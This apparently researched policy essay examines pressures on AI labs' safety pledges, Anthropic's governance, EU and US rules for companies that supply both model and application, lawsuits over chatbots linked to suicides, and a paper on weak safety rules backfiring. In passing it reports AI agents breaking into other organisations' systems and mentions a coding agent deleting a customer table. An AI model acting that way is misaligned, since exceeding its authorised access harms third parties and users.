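Competition between models could explain most of the pressure to weaken these promises, even if labs sold no applications. A lab that sold only API access would also lose customers to a better model, probably faster. Meta is a rough comparison because it has an advertising business and doesn't depend on selling AI. It delayed a model over safety and security, yet Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Meta is no keener on slowing down than Anthropic, which we wouldn't expect if dependence on AI revenue were the main obstacle, though one company is weak evidence.

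In his September essay, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, though he also called it reckless to go too fast. Many people at Anthropic held this view before the company had much revenue, so it can't simply be an excuse invented to protect sales. But it supports what a growing company would want to do anyway, so it is hard to know how Anthropic would act if this view conflicted with its commercial interests.

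The government has pressed Anthropic both to relax its limits on use and to answer questions about the safety of its products. In February, the month Anthropic dropped its pledge, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It didn't give way on those uses and took the government to court, which makes it less likely that it dropped the pledge to placate Washington. In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information, partly about product safety. Anthropic told investors that such scrutiny could delay launches.

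Pressure from staff probably contributed too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his call for a slowdown soon afterwards. A lab can't easily replace its best researchers, so ignoring their objections can also hurt its business.

Fear of liability gives even a purely profit-seeking lab a reason to stop after an accident. When Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems, for example, the victims could sue. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

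Liability deters the largest harms less well, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. But if the company is worth $2 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is at most $2 billion, so a release that earned them $5 billion would look profitable. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains pauses after break-ins better than it would explain a pause to prevent a catastrophe.

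### Who could order a longer delay at Anthropic

Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, and that pauses in training could delay revenue. Such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so they make a future delay a little easier, but they don't commit Anthropic to one. thezvi thinks Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. Anthropic also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly, which is when a promise to delay would matter.

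Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors room to choose safety over profit. The law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors could therefore defend either a delay or a launch.

Ordinary shareholders can't vote Anthropic's founders out for delaying a model, because the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many other shares they own. The main business partners hold non-voting shares. According to thezvi, they include Google and Amazon, which earn money when customers use Claude. Public investors can still sell their shares, which would reduce the value of employees' pay and make it harder to raise money for the next data centre.

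Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to restrain the founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust "kinda" elects that majority. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, giving directors appointed by the trust a majority. thezvi thinks the trust is well suited to overseeing a company but not equipped to judge AI safety, so its directors might have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is too dangerous to release.

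The founders can also overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees would lose money in a long pause, which might make them reluctant to hold the company to a promise to stop. But their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, so the employees with the most votes have already given up some of the money they would lose in a pause.

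## How does the law treat a company that supplies both the model and the application?

The EU's AI Act gives such a company two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the application. In the US, state laws on frontier models and state laws on chatbots can both apply to it, but legislators wrote them separately, and some harms are covered by neither. Someone hurt by a chatbot can more easily choose whom to sue when one company made both the chatbot and its model. US courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product.

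### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as Claude Opus, can do many different tasks and be built into many applications. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). ChatGPT and Claude Code are therefore systems with models inside them. The European Commission says an AI agent will usually be a system too, because it normally has an interface.

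Under the AI Act, a company that puts a model or a system on the market under its own name is its provider. If a startup sells a legal tool built on Claude, Anthropic is the provider of the model and the startup is the provider of the system. If Anthropic sells its own legal tool, it is the provider of both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that a "downstream provider" can be a company whose model is its own and "vertically integrated". Under Recital 97, a lab that builds its own model into its own product counts as having placed that model on the market, so the duties for models apply as well as those for systems.

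The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts integrating a model into an application as a way of placing the model on the market. Otherwise, a lab could keep its best model out of the API, sell it only inside its own applications and claim that it had never put a model on the market. The FAQ also counts internal use that is essential to a service for outsiders. These are interpretations, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

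The Act excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so it may not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

### A hiring tool and a medical tool

Suppose a lab uses its own frontier model in two products for European customers, one that ranks job applicants and one that looks for signs of cancer in medical scans.

As the model's provider, the lab must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with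 fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The two products bring further duties because the Act classes both as high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the data used to develop it, build in logs and human oversight, and monitor it after sale. These duties were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, postponed them.

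| | The model | Hiring tool | Medical tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, plus testing and security for the largest models | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight, accuracy | The same, alongside the rules for medical devices |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Does the Act require an outside assessment before sale? | No | No | Yes |
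| Supervisor | The EU's AI Office | The EU's AI Office | National authorities |

The lab can therefore assess its own hiring tool, much as it assesses its own models under its voluntary framework. A regulator can check the hiring tool's assessment later. The medical tool needs an independent assessor. The Commission may remove some of the Act's duties for medical tools where medical-device law already gives equal protection.

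A system that is on the market before its deadline is exempt from most of the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A lab could use this exemption by launching the hiring tool in November 2027, but probably not for long. Labs put new models into their products several times a year, and replacing the model would be hard to describe as a minor change. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether it counts as a significant one.

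Once the duties apply, the Act covers products that become riskier while their models stay the same, which the labs' own frameworks mostly miss. A change that the original assessment didn't plan for is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A lab that let its hiring tool reject applicants without asking a recruiter would probably have to assess the tool again. The rule wouldn't apply to a general assistant that gained permission to send email, because the assistant isn't a high-risk system.

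Whether a general assistant becomes high-risk depends largely on what its provider says it is for. A lab can state that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. If another company does so, that company takes on the provider's duties, and the lab doesn't have to hand over its documentation. A lab that advertises a plugin for screening applicants would struggle to use this exemption, since a system's purpose under the Act depends partly on its sales and promotional material.

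The Act gives independent companies some help. If a startup builds a hiring tool on the lab's model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the startup needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The startup could use the rule to get information that the lab's own product team already has, but the rule doesn't oblige the lab to sell to the startup.

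The rules for model providers usually don't apply to application companies that adapt a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company such as Harvey becomes a model provider only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

### One supervisor for both layers

Article 75 of the original Act let the European Commission's AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had made both the system and its model. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also gave the AI Office responsibility for AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the change took effect on 2 August 2026.

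The Omnibus also ends the AI Office's responsibility for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and for systems used in the administration of justice, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. National authorities also keep responsibility for systems for critical infrastructure and some systems belonging to police, border authorities and financial institutions.

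The AI Office supervises both the lab's hiring tool and the model inside it. National authorities supervise the medical tool, while the AI Office supervises its model. An employer that uses the hiring tool answers to its national authority, unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the lab. A startup selling a competing hiring tool built on the same model also answers to national authorities, so two nearly identical products can have different supervisors because only one comes from the company that trained the model.

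The AI Office can inspect a lab's premises, demand access to its systems and require it to keep records. It can fine the lab up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year for most breaches, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue would be about $138 million for 2025 and just over $1 billion for the 12 months to September 2026. If a lab ignores an order, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

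A single supervisor makes sense for an integrated product. When a hiring tool treats applicants unfairly, the cause may be the model, a filter or the instructions in the harness, and the AI Office can ask one company for records on all three. But a national authority that suspects a breach can only ask the AI Office to act, and may wait four months to hear whether it will. The Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have enough staff but doesn't set a number.

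The AI Office can't yet enforce most of the high-risk duties on the hiring tool, since they don't apply until December 2027. It can already enforce the Act's bans, one of which covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty and are likely to cause significant harm. That ban might apply to a chatbot that made vulnerable people dependent on it. But the chatbot must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour, which would be hard to prove for a product that people say they enjoy.

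### US state laws by layer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at frontier developers.

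California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It applies to the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. The operator must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. It must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be children to take a break. SB 243 lets injured users sue, whereas only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

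The law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant like ChatGPT does that kind of work, but many people also use it for company, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover it. If so, the duties for a companion product fall as follows:

| Law | Lab runs its own app | Startup runs an app on the lab's model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Lab publishes its framework and reports serious incidents | Lab owes the same, and the startup usually owes nothing |
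| SB 243 | Lab owes users the protocol, notices and protections for children | Startup owes users these protections |

A lab with its own app has to comply with laws on models and laws on applications, but the two operate separately. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Harm to thousands of chatbot users, one at a time over a year, would not meet that definition. SB 243 requires specific precautions against some of those harms, but it doesn't require the operator to measure emotional dependence or to withdraw the product if dependence becomes common.

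The frontier laws also handle new features poorly, as the frameworks do. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but a lab could reasonably argue that connecting the model to a user's email isn't a substantial modification.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known case against an AI lab over its own product is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had been using ChatGPT. They make seven claims, including wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability requires them to prove that ChatGPT is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a legal analysis, says the Raines argue that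 ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

Part of the family's complaint concerns the application more than the model. They allege that OpenAI had technology that could block conversations and used it to stop requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Since OpenAI controls both layers, the family doesn't need to establish which layer failed before deciding whom to sue. They sued several OpenAI companies, Sam Altman personally, and unnamed employees and investors.

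OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Causation will probably be the hardest part of these cases for families to prove.

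Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit in Florida shows how one court treated separate suppliers of the model and the application. Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the startup that ran the app, its two founders, who had previously worked at Google, and Google itself. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that it had helped integrate its model into the app.

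That ruling suggests that selling only the model doesn't protect a lab from product liability, although Garcia would also have had to prove that Google played a part in making the app defective. The distinction between design and ideas may be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but a chatbot's replies are both the words users complain about and the result of how the company trained it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the decision remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case, and courts in California don't have to follow it.

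A California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but it doesn't decide who is right. The name "Product Liability Cases" doesn't mean the court has found that ChatGPT is a product.

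A federal case is also going ahead, in which the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself says ChatGPT drove him to it. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He refused because he had "substantial doubt" that a state case brought by the mother's estate would resolve the dispute, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), a case page with later updates. His decision was about which courts should hear the claims, so it reveals little about whether OpenAI is liable.

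If the courts decide that ChatGPT isn't a product, the families can still pursue their negligence claims. They would then need to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, which would make the company's internal tests and launch decisions more important as evidence.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids the American argument over what counts as a product by explicitly including software, and AI systems with it. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

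The directive treats a component's maker much as the Florida judge treated Google. If a defect in a lab's model makes a startup's application dangerous, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, which matters when the startup has no money. If the defect is only in the startup's harness, the lab isn't liable. A lab that makes both the model and the harness is liable for a defect in either.

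The company also remains liable for defects it introduces through updates while it controls the product. This applies to a hosted product like ChatGPT, which OpenAI can change every week. A substantially modified product counts as a new one, so an assistant launched before December 2026 can come under the new rules after a major upgrade.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but only individuals can claim compensation. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If a coding agent deleted a company's customer table, the company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, whether or not that supplier had also trained the model.

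### When a weak safety rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to study which layer regulators should target. In the simplest version, a lab first gives its technology some level of safety. A specialist company then adapts the technology for a particular use and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue in a proportion agreed beforehand. Each company pays for its own safety work, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

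In the paper's numerical example, a product with safety level *s* earns revenue of *s*, and a company that raises safety by *x* pays *x*². If the lab and the specialist split the revenue equally, each gets only half of what its safety work earns, so it stops when a further small increase in safety would cost more than its half of the added revenue. Each company therefore adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5.

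Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, when the product is already safer than that. The lab realises that if it contributes nothing, the specialist will still have to reach 0.49 alone, and will do so because it still makes a tiny profit. So the lab contributes nothing, which saves all its costs and loses it hardly any revenue, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

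The table applies the same formulas to other rules and to a single company that does both jobs:

| Case | Lab's contribution | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
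| One company does both, with no rule | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 in total | (same company) |

If the companies split revenue equally, any safety minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the lab earns more by contributing as before, and a minimum somewhat above 0.5 improves safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share and costs rise in this way. In their simulations, the effect is larger when the lab takes more of the revenue.

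Rules for both companies work much better. When the lab must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without rules. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. They couldn't get the same result from an informal agreement, because once the lab had done its part, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised.

A company that supplies both the model and the application gets all the revenue from its safety work, so it chooses a safety level of 1 even without a rule. One owner charged less than two monopolists in the earlier pricing example for a similar reason. The weak rule also can't backfire in the same way, because there is no second company to leave the safety work to.

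This is a real argument for letting labs make applications, but it relies on customers paying for safety. They may pay for a coding agent that doesn't delete their files, but they are less likely to pay for protection against a cyberattack on someone else. If customers paid only a tenth as much for each unit of safety as in the original example, two separate companies would choose a safety level of 0.05 and a combined company would choose 0.1. Integration would still double the level, but 0.1 is far below 1, which would be the best level if safety were worth as much to society as in that example.

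The AI Act is closer to the version with rules for both companies, since it sets separate requirements for a startup's high-risk tool and the lab's model. SB 243 is closer to the version that can backfire, because it regulates the operator of a companion app but not the lab that supplies the model. The comparison is loose, since SB 243 requires particular precautions rather than an overall level of safety, and a supplier that neglected the risk of self-harm could still face a lawsuit like Garcia's. A lab that runs the app itself also has to pay for the precautions SB 243 requires.
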